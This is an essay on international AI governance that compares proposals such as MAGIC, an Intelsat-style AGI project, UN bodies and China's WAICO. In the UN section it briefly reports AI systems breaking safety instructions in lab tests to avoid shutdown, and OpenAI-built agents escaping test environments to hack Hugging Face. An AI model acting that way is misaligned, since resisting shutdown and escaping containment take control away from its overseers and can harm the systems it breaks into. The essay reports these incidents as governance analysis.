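MAGIC would still need inspection, since somebody has to find hidden training runs. Its members would verify one another's enforcement. *Taking control* (2023), which combines MAGIC with a worldwide cap on computing, would also make the consortium responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere. But as under the 1946 plan, inspectors would have an easier question to answer, because any large run outside the consortium would be illegal, however carefully its developer had planned it.

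Belfield would limit ownership to the United States, allied democracies and their leading companies, in a partnership that would operate alongside his inspection agency. He bases this on the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, in which allies share the costs and receive different levels of access while the United States leads. He acknowledges that the F-35 became notorious for delays and overspending. The partnership would start with one pilot AI model and pay for larger computing clusters only if the pilot went well.

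People in member countries could query the partnership's model through a central service, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access locally. Belfield compares this local licensing to a central enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations. His International AI Agency would monitor the licensees for copying and dangerous modifications. Local licensing would make members less dependent on the centre, but it would also put a copy of the model in every country that chose it.

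The partnership would allow rival projects, but chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, and perhaps exclusively. It would pass those chips on once it had moved to the next generation. Outside companies could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. Belfield would exclude China for fear of espionage, but share some test results to reassure it. He leaves what the Global South might bargain for to further research, so his partnership would mostly spread benefits among countries that are already rich.

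The Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, is much less exclusive. It could buy access from AI companies or pay them to develop suitable systems, much as Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. It might obtain lower prices, better coverage of neglected languages and deeper access than companies normally allow. Governments could make membership depend on joining a safety regime. The collaborative could also use its own systems defensively, for instance to repair security flaws in critical infrastructure.

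This proposal involves no monopoly, so the collaborative would control only its own models. If it bought access from companies, it would be an aid programme with favourable contract terms. If it trained frontier models itself, it would add one more frontier developer. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that a neutral coalition with powerful AI might calm a race, because a country that fell behind would have less to fear. That is possible, but the coalition would do nothing to stop other developers from racing.

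### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

Recent proposals borrow from the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, which began in 1964 as a joint venture between governments and telecommunications companies. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a history by the research organisation Forethought, finds that the United States could have built a global satellite network alone, but chose to have partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries.

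The founding terms appear in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to what they paid in. Their shares were based on estimates of telephone traffic, with 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex has 61.0%.) Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% between them, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6%.

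The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote. On fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, it also needed support from partners with at least 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so with their support the United States could eventually pass those decisions without Europe.

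The Europeans accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. A permanent agreement, INTELSAT (1971), took effect in 1973. It transferred ownership of the satellites to the organisation and tied each member's investment to its actual use of them. No governor could cast more than 40% of the board's votes. Important decisions needed two-thirds, so a country with 40% could still block them unless all but three governors were in favour. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the American share had fallen to 19% by the mid-1990s but was still the largest. Members privatised Intelsat in 2001, after regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had taken much of its business.

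Intelsat did spread benefits. It reached every inhabited continent by 1969 and charged all users the same rate for the same type of service. When competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, poorer countries paid less too. Forethought counts this among the reasons rich members lost interest in Intelsat.

Members could also use inventions made under Intelsat contracts without paying royalties. The UK Foreign Office text makes an exception for inventions that concern launchers, probably because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a nuclear warhead. Governments could therefore share satellite technology without sharing missile technology. Frontier AI is harder to divide in this way, because the same model may help to design both a medicine and a poison.

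### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes adapting the satellite scheme to AI. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, would not be a founder, in the hope that China might join later. One or more existing AI companies would develop the AI under contract.

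The United States would own 52% of the project and the other founders 15% between them. Later members and investors could buy 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission. These countries would also get cheap structured access and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Any other country would lose all AI-related trade.

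Voting power would depend on ownership, although companies that bought shares would get no vote. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that no government could use them alone. Every founder would have a switch that could shut down the data centres.

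These rules would give the smaller founders some real protection, but most other countries would have very little say. If about 185 countries shared the reserved 10%, one with 50 million people would own roughly 0.06% of the project. A board seat would require more than 1%, and only India and China could come close to that from the reserved shares alone.

Forethought proposes an American majority because it thinks the United States would refuse anything less. But America's partners have more to bargain with than they had in 1964, because some of them control critical steps in chipmaking, whereas Europe then had no satellite technology to withhold.

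| Proposal | Who holds the weights | Who may use the models | Rival frontier projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium, in a closed facility | Members receive research results first and safe general systems later | Members ban them |
| Belfield's partnership | The partnership, and possibly a licensee in each member country | Users in member countries | Legal, but last in line for new chips |
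| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | The founders, each with an encrypted part | Members, and other countries in good standing through structured access | Need the project's approval above 10^27 operations |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | The collaborative or its contractors | Members and people whom the market serves badly | Legal |

A joint developer can slow a race only if it restricts its rivals, which would require the leading states to act against their own companies. An allied monopoly would also leave out China unless it chose to join.

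### The Enterprise

Intelsat succeeded because the United States, which had the satellites, wanted it to exist. The Enterprise, a seabed mining company planned under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, had no such backer. The convention declared the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of mankind, and created the International Seabed Authority to manage them, with the Enterprise as its own mining company. Each private applicant would propose two sites of equal estimated value and leave one for the Enterprise or a developing country. Governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half of it through interest-free loans. Mining companies would have to sell the Enterprise their technology on commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent equipment on the open market.

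The United States refused to sign, and other industrial countries held back. To win them over, governments adopted another agreement in 1994 that removed both the duty to finance a mine and the compulsory sale of technology. The Authority's secretariat was to carry out the Enterprise's functions until the Enterprise could begin mining through joint ventures.

By 2025 the Enterprise had still not mined anything. Shared ownership only partly explains this, since nobody else had begun commercial mining in the international seabed. But other contractors had moved ahead of it, and several of the reserved sites had gone to companies sponsored by developing states, including the subsidiary of a Canadian firm. In April 2025 the US president ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, including for the international seabed. The United States, whose money and technology the Enterprise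 had most needed, was now preparing to mine without the Authority. A jointly owned AI developer with equal votes and compulsory technology transfer could expect similar treatment from the states that lead in AI.

### Power, theft and the companies

If only one project were developing the most powerful AI, it would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Belfield accepts that his proposed partnership might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to just one, but argues that rising costs are already concentrating the industry and that a government would find it harder to abuse a project its allies could observe. He ranks the allied project above a private or purely national one on five of seven counts, including safety and legitimacy. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the one for legitimacy looks generous because he expects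 the United States to make the decisions and keep the computers on its own territory. Allies who objected could only protest or leave.

Forethought's proposal offers allies more protection, through shutdown switches and divided model weights. But the weights have to be decrypted before the model can run, and half of the project's computing would be in the United States. The protection would fail if the host government could tamper with the hardware.

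Combining AI development in one project would also give thieves a single target. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, passed secrets from the wartime American bomb project to the Soviet Union, and Belfield notes that his example still feeds worries about including allies. But several poorly guarded companies may be no safer. Belfield reports that in 2024 none of them reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none could be expected to stop criminal syndicates or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. A government could impose stricter protection, but the intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and windowless offices would put off many researchers. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that safety research might advance faster with many independent groups. They would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though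 it would be harder to guard than a single project.

The leading AI companies are the hardest partners to win over. According to a US Senate report, Intelsat was created because individual companies were reluctant to bear the risks of a global satellite system. AI companies have shown no such reluctance, and were already willing to invest tens of billions of dollars when Belfield wrote in 2024.

The satellite industry was less reluctant than the Senate's account implies. Forethought recounts that the telephone company AT&T told its regulator in 1960 that it planned its own global system, which would probably have mainly served routes between rich countries. Congress blocked this plan in 1962 by creating a new company, COMSAT, and dividing its shares equally between the public and the existing carriers. The government had strong leverage because it controlled all of the country's launch rockets.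 It has no comparable leverage over AI, where private companies own almost all of the chips.

Supporters of joint ownership would therefore have to offer the companies something. Belfield suggests a share of the profits, along with land, permits, energy and security, which governments can arrange more easily than companies can. He thinks nationalisation is unlikely because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. Forethought's proposal would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over when to pause. Such an offer would be attractive if frontier training became too expensive for even the largest companies. As long as investors keep funding its training, a leading company would be giving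 up its independence for a contract, and would probably agree only if its own government left it little choice.

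## The case for separate bodies for risk and benefit

A dual-mandate agency and a jointly owned developer both require governments to settle risk and benefit together. Supporters of separate bodies object that a dispute over one can then block the other. For example, industrial countries' objections to the Enterprise delayed their acceptance of the whole UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, including its rules on navigation and fishing.

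The two tasks also need different members. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. Rules for frontier AI therefore need only a few signatories, but they would achieve little without these two. A programme for countries with no AI industry needs willing donors and recipients, and could begin without the United States or China.

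A small group can also move faster. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* warns that international standard-setting tends to be slow while frontier AI changes quickly, and suggests that frontier states might have to deal with urgent risks first. Development work takes years however quickly the models improve, because it involves training engineers, collecting data in local languages and connecting universities to reliable electricity. Few experts who can trace chips or test a model for dangerous abilities know how to do these things.

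The two bodies would also differ in how much secrecy they need. An inspectorate would handle trade secrets and perhaps military ones, so it would have to limit what its own members could see. Aid donors usually want openness. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which proposes a Global Fund for AI, recommends making all contributions and decisions public.

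One organisation could handle most of these differences with separate departments, as the IAEA does for technical cooperation and safeguards. But the IAEA's departments answer to the same Board, so a government angry about inspections can retaliate against the aid programme. The main argument for separate bodies is therefore that they would keep a dispute over one function from spreading to the other.

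### Four institutions for eight tasks

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* lists eight tasks for international governance and groups them into four possible institutions.

| Institution | Tasks | Existing models | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Little research to draw on; political interference |
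| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards and help states apply them; possibly monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips | IAEA, the international aviation body, the Financial Action Task Force | Persuading states to join; fast-changing risks; deciding which systems to cover |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop AI systems and give people access to them | Gavi and similar health partnerships | Dangerous uses of the same systems; weak infrastructure and education |
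| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on technical safety | CERN and the ITER fusion project | Getting access to companies' models; drawing safety researchers away from those companies |

Research on the risks of advanced AI was much less extensive than research on climate change, where the climate panel's most recent assessment at the time drew on 14,000 scientific papers. A commission with members from every region would have more authority, but might find it harder to agree on anything. The governance organisation would have to decide which systems were dangerous enough to regulate. That would be difficult because billions of people already use AI, and frontier models soon become outdated and widely available.

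*International Institutions for Advanced AI* gives some support to separation, because it does not count any of the four rule-making tasks (setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs) as a way of spreading beneficial technology. Managing risk and spreading benefits still overlap a little, because the paper also notes that developers may refuse to export powerful AI to countries with unsuitable regulation. An expert who helps a government write sound safety rules may therefore also help it buy better AI.

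The institutions could also work together. For example, limiting the Collaborative to states in the safety regime would restore conditional access without requiring a single agency. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* leaves open whether some other grouping of the tasks would work better.

### Governing without a centre

Together, the four institutions would form a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment argued in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI is too varied for one institution to govern and that a regime complex is the realistic prospect.

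Something like this separation already exists. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes AI governance as taking place at three levels at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, and UN processes open to every country. One advantage is that trouble at one level need not stop work at the others. A White House adviser told the Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", but the United States was still willing to make a deal with China.

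Coordinating so many bodies is hardest for small countries. A government with two AI specialists cannot send them to a scientific panel, a standards committee, a fund's board and a regional coalition in the same month. Large countries can attend everything and take each issue to whichever body suits them best. Many small countries are only starting to take part. Of the countries at the UN's first general meeting on AI governance in July 2026, 111 had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

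Money can also go to the same places twice and miss others. The United Nations financing report warns of duplicated administration, competition between funds and disagreement about which measures work. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, recent announcements might leave out 48 vulnerable states in other regions.

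Two separate bodies could both miss some dangers. Suppose a fund pays for a regional data centre. The fund's staff know who the customers are but have no duty to look for dangerous training runs. The inspectorate has that duty but may never see the customer list. The two bodies would need an agreement to share information, and the recipients might then regard the fund's staff as inspectors.

### The United Nations as a working example

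UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in 2023. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, published in September 2024, did not recommend creating an international AI agency at that stage. The members thought that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. In the meantime, they proposed several lighter bodies, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a network for building skills and a global fund.

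In 2025 the General Assembly created the first two of these, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through resolution 79/325. Neither can make rules or inspect anyone. The panel has 40 experts from every region, who serve in a personal capacity. Like the climate panel, it must be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and a comprehensive one is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). On risk, the panel found that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that some systems have broken their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. On benefit, it found that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but that adoption in the Global South lags far behind. Access alone does not bring equal benefits, because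 people also need data, skills and working institutions. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The UN has thus divided the work by function rather than by risk and benefit. One panel can study both subjects because it neither sells AI nor polices it. It can also work fairly quickly. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the panel had published a detailed account of the incident by the time the General Assembly opened in September. A text that needed every government's approval would probably have taken longer.

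### What the Geneva meeting agreed

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In his opening speech, published in the United Nations' *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, Guterres warned that a patchwork of incompatible rules "raises costs, divides the world — and protects no one", and asked for common baselines for frontier systems.

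The co-chairs' conclusions, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe four areas of emerging convergence:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks and build real capacity to use it.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can benefit, so sustained investment is essential.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and children in particular, at every stage of AI development and use.
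- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The list does not include common baselines for frontier systems. The delegates found it easier to agree about unequal access than about limits on the most powerful models, as supporters of separate bodies would expect. However, their agreement that investment is essential does not commit anyone to pay for it. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027.

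### A fund without much money

The Global Fund for AI has made slower progress. The United Nations financing report of July 2025, which governments had requested the year before, sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". The fund would focus on the lowest tier, where electricity is unreliable, specialists are few and governments often have no plan for AI. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

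The goal is for every country to have at least some computing power, data, trained people and models it can adapt, along with a national strategy and links to other countries' work. The report estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries up one tier in two to four years. The fund would release grants as countries reached agreed milestones.

All contributions would be voluntary. Governments and foundations would provide most of the money, and large technology platforms might donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $1 billion a year this way, the platforms would need to handle between $2 trillion and $10 trillion of such transactions annually. A precedent is the airline ticket charge that helps fund the health agency Unitaid, but it has raised only about $2.5 billion since 2006, even though it is compulsory in some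 countries.

Guterres asked for a $3 billion fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In July he told the Geneva meeting that he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations. In late November, more than sixteen months after the financing report, the fund was still a proposal. Governments had announced much larger sums for AI elsewhere, but according to the financing report, several announcements did not identify the source of the money.

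Even if donors gave the full $3 billion, it would equal about 0.6% of one year's private investment in AI infrastructure. Guterres told delegates in Geneva that this investment had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year, and called public investment in AI capacity for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison.

### The call from Barbados

On 23 November 2026, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wanted it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency and independent oversight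 of advanced models. It would also include support to help every country put these into practice.

This last element makes risk and benefit hard to separate. Guterres wants every country to be able to test whether AI works safely in local conditions, since models often perform worse and can be less safe in, for example, African languages and Caribbean creoles. A health ministry that learns to test a chatbot in its own language gets a safer and more useful product. A risk body and a capacity fund would each have reason to pay for that training, or to leave it to the other.

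The summit's participants also discussed risk and benefit together. Xinhua reports that they urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control, and proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country some computing power. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to take up both the framework and the fund.

The UN's experience suggests that governments can quickly set up separate bodies that only study or discuss AI. They created the panel and the Dialogue about a year after the advisory body proposed them, and would probably not have moved so fast on a body that could inspect American and Chinese data centres. But separation has not so far made it easy to verify how companies develop frontier AI or to fund the spread of its benefits. The UN still has no institution that can do the former, and its benefit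 fund has not opened yet.

### Benefits in a treaty about risk

A treaty focused on risk still has to address benefits, if only to attract countries without frontier AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) keeps its provisions on benefits as short as possible. The draft treaty would ban AI systems above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require states to regulate those above 10^21. States would also have to declare where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips and report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council.

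Article VII, on benefits, is a single sentence. Each party would "collaborate in good-faith" to establish effective measures for distributing the potential benefits of safe AI around the world. The article gives no amount or deadline and does not identify who would pay. It is weaker than Article IV of the nuclear treaty, which at least obliges states to help if they can.

Miotti's draft also commits states to negotiate an international agency. Article VI would give this agency three jobs: verifying compliance, researching how to control very powerful AI, and adjusting the thresholds. It would have no duty to distribute anything. A state that broke the cap would not clearly lose any benefits, because the treaty does not tie benefits to compliance. This arrangement is much looser than the single consortium in the MAGIC proposal, which Miotti had previously co-written.

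A short clause on benefits makes the treaty easier to negotiate, since governments can agree on a ban without first agreeing on an aid budget. But countries without frontier AI would give up the right to train even a GPT-4-scale model in return for only a promise of future talks.

### The reply from supporters of one agency

Supporters of a single agency would object that a separate fund has no leverage. Under the UN plan, a country would earn its grants by reaching milestones in building AI capacity. It could reach all of them while letting a reckless developer operate within its borders, and the fund would have no reason to stop paying. The fund's managers might even resist calls to cut the country off, because doing so would hurt their own results.

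Defenders of separate bodies can answer that leverage need not come from aid. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* suggests that states could refuse to import AI from countries that the governance organisation had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar suggestion in a message to the Barbados summit. According to allAfrica, he argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Such restrictions would put pressure on frontier AI companies, which want customers but have no use for development grants.

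Withdrawing grants would put pressure on the wrong countries. Countries in the lowest tier are the least able to train a dangerous system, while the United States and China would never apply to the fund. This could change if dangerous AI became cheap enough to build anywhere, or if developers moved to countries with weak laws.

The second objection is that a fund with nothing to offer donors in return may go unfunded. The slow progress of the Global Fund for AI supports this, but the record in global health is much better. The United Nations financing report notes that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, although it has no regulatory role. Gavi nearly doubled its funding in the first five years of its vaccine-bond programme. Donor governments made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds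 against those pledges so that Gavi could spend the money at once.

AI may be harder to finance in this way. A health fund can count the people it has treated, whereas a national AI strategy may sit unused. The United Nations report suggests bonds for data centres, but a donor could still be repaying a 20-year bond long after the chips it paid for are obsolete. Borrowing would make more sense for the buildings and power lines, which last longer.

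A single agency would not be sure of more money either, since Belfield's plan for one does not name a funder for its benefits. A treaty that tied a separate fund to the safety rules would give the fund a steadier income, but a dispute over the rules could again stop the payments.

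## The case for putting access and development first

The proposals so far mostly treat countries without frontier AI as signatories for a leading state to win over or as recipients of a donor's help. A fourth camp starts from what these countries want for themselves. Its members regard exclusion from AI as the most pressing harm. They insist that each state may choose how to develop and regulate the technology, and they suspect that safety rules written by the leading states protect those states' lead. They would build an organisation to spread AI and leave most risk control to national governments.

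China, the most powerful supporter of this position, has turned it into a treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). States have not signed an agreement to create any of the inspection agencies or joint developers described so far.

### Exclusion, sovereignty and suspicion

When President Xi Jinping announced WAICO, he promised to help the Global South bridge the AI divide and to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). He was presumably thinking of earlier technologies that enriched the few countries that sold them and not the many that bought them. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, observes that WAICO treats AI safety itself as a matter of giving capabilities to states that lack them.

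This makes some sense because a country needs its own specialists to test the AI it imports. China has also promised an AI-powered weather-warning system, which would be both a benefit and a safety measure in a country with frequent storms.

The argument for putting access first is weaker for the dangers that worry the other camps most. If a developer in California or Hangzhou lost control of a powerful system, Lesotho would be at risk however many engineers it had trained. Supporters of access can reply that Lesotho could do nothing about that system anyway, and that the United States and China should deal with it between themselves. But that would exclude small countries in another way, by giving them no say over a danger they share.

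The claim that each state may choose its own path goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023. The text that China (2025) submitted to a UN commission gives development and security equal weight. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing on Chinese standard-setting for European readers, identifies national sovereignty as one of the initiative's two most important principles. Other governments use similar language. The leaders of nine Eurasian states appeal to "respect for diverse civilizations" in a declaration reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, and all nine states have signed the WAICO agreement.

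In practice, this principle discourages members from judging one another's AI laws. China and Western safety researchers both want AI to remain under human control, for example, but Chatham House argues that in China this effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. The sovereignty principle would be as useful to a government that wants to use AI for censorship as to one that wants to protect a local language.

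The suspicion of safety rules comes largely from American export controls. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's comparison of an open and inclusive path centred on WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. The Chinese government says American limits on advanced chips and model weights are attempts to preserve technological hegemony.

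Some of the plans for a single agency give reason to suspect that the rules would favour those already leading in AI. Belfield's proposed chip agreement would let a handful of chipmaking states decide who may buy the best hardware, and the US government has already let companies sell chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Established companies can also afford a costly licence more easily than new ones can. But a rule can favour the leaders and still reduce a real danger, and some rules would hurt the leaders most. Miotti's cap on training would stop frontier work in American and Chinese companies, while a country with no AI industry would lose an option it cannot yet use.

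### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and China Daily's *每日一词* (2025) dates the proposal to 26 July 2025. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) reports that officials presented it as an answer to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligence divide". By June 2026 the Chinese government was stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

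Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories. Guterres attended, and the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO is nevertheless outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

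Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed later, at a meeting described in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC also lists Tanzania, Dominica and Georgia, for a total of 37 members, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported 38 in November. Chatham House describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, although they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. SESEC's list does not include the United States, India, Nigeria or any member of the European Union.

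The agreement enters into force once three states have ratified it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month and told its foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Kazakov's *Agreement to Create a World AI Cooperation Organization Accepted* (2026), a report in Russian dated 18 November. One more acceptance was then needed from the other signatories. On 10 November, EconoTimes described WAICO as still preparing to become fully operational.

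WAICO went from proposal to signature in less than a year, whereas nearly three years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the approval of the IAEA Statute. One likely reason is that WAICO requires much less of its members.

### What members agreed to

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the founding agreement article by article. By the account of Magliveras (2026), Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

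- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all;
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI;
- to bridge the AI divide by making AI technologies and services more accessible;
- to address the risks and impacts of AI collectively, while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

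Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI and lists its functions. WAICO is to match members that need technology with members that can supply it, help members build AI capacity, and encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem. It is also to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, promote global governance that converges with the UN process, and cooperate with other international organisations.

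The agreement creates only two bodies, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its own chairperson, taking fair geographical distribution into account, and may admit observers and set up subsidiary bodies. Unlike the IAEA's Board, it reserves no seats for the most advanced members.

The Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of its members attend. Members first seek consensus but, if every effort fails, may decide by two-thirds of those present and voting, so China could in principle be outvoted. With 29 members, 20 must attend, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives the figure as 13, which would be enough only if someone abstained.) With 38 members, 26 must attend and 18 votes could be enough.

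Magliveras worries more about what would happen if only three states ratified. Two members would then be enough to hold a meeting, and one could pass a decision if the other abstained. The organisation would in effect be bilateral. The low threshold lets WAICO start quickly, but its future would be in doubt if other signatories were slow to ratify.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. That scale has ten classes, plus another for the least developed countries. The Council may also take account of members' wealth. WAICO can earn revenue from cooperative projects and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. An AI company could therefore help fund an organisation that aligns AI standards.

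Any state may apply to join. The agreement sets no criteria, but the Council must approve each application. A member may leave with at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes.

### Is it a dual mandate?

WAICO's purposes cover both access and risk, which is close to a dual mandate, but its functions are mostly about spreading the technology. They include matching supply with demand, building capacity and supporting open-source AI. No function deals specifically with dangerous systems, although members could use the one on governance rules and technical standards to agree on safety tests.

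Magliveras does not describe WAICO as having any power to inspect a data centre, demand a company's records or punish a member. On standards, the agreement refers to alignment, consensus and shared practice. He thinks WAICO might still produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. That seems optimistic, because a member that lost a vote could dispute whether a duty to "align" obliged it to change its laws.

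China has also told prospective members to expect few restrictions. In *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, Sun and Zhou (2026) describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. They write that membership will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with third parties. They list three priorities for it, none of which is reducing risk: capacity building, practical projects that match supply with demand, and support for the UN.

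The IAEA also began mainly as a promoter of nuclear energy, but its Statute set out inspectors' rights from the beginning, so governments could later use powers that already existed. WAICO's members would have to negotiate such powers first.

According to Magliveras, the WAICO agreement does not make access conditional on safe behaviour. WAICO does not yet own computers or models it could withhold, and a member that downloads an open-weight model keeps it whatever the Council decides. China can still cut off the training, equipment or services it provides itself, without a Council vote.

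### The benefits promised so far

The most specific promise is about 5,000 training places for developing countries. Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, lists it with WAICO's launch as a main outcome of the July conference. According to Chatham House, China plans to offer the places through cooperation centres linked to the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. CEIAS also mentions seminars and the weather-warning system.

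If China divided the 5,000 places equally among the other 36 countries on SESEC's list, each would receive about 140. That could make a difference to the civil service of a small country such as Togo, but very little to Indonesia's. Members would probably get fewer than 140 each, because the African Union includes many countries outside WAICO.

These promises are China's, and it was making similar ones before WAICO existed. CEIAS calls the organisation "mostly" an institutional container for activities that already happen bilaterally, and says it is not yet clear whether the announcement will lead to concrete projects. WAICO was still preparing for full operation in November, so any help that had reached its members by then must have come mainly from China's own programmes. WAICO could still be useful if it let small countries compare offers and bargain together, but China would have less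 reason to want that.

Open-weight models may be worth more to members than the training places. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked in the top three on one index of model performance. Chatham House notes that it is much cheaper to run than the leading American models. A country can use Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models, which have had nearly a billion downloads, without joining WAICO.

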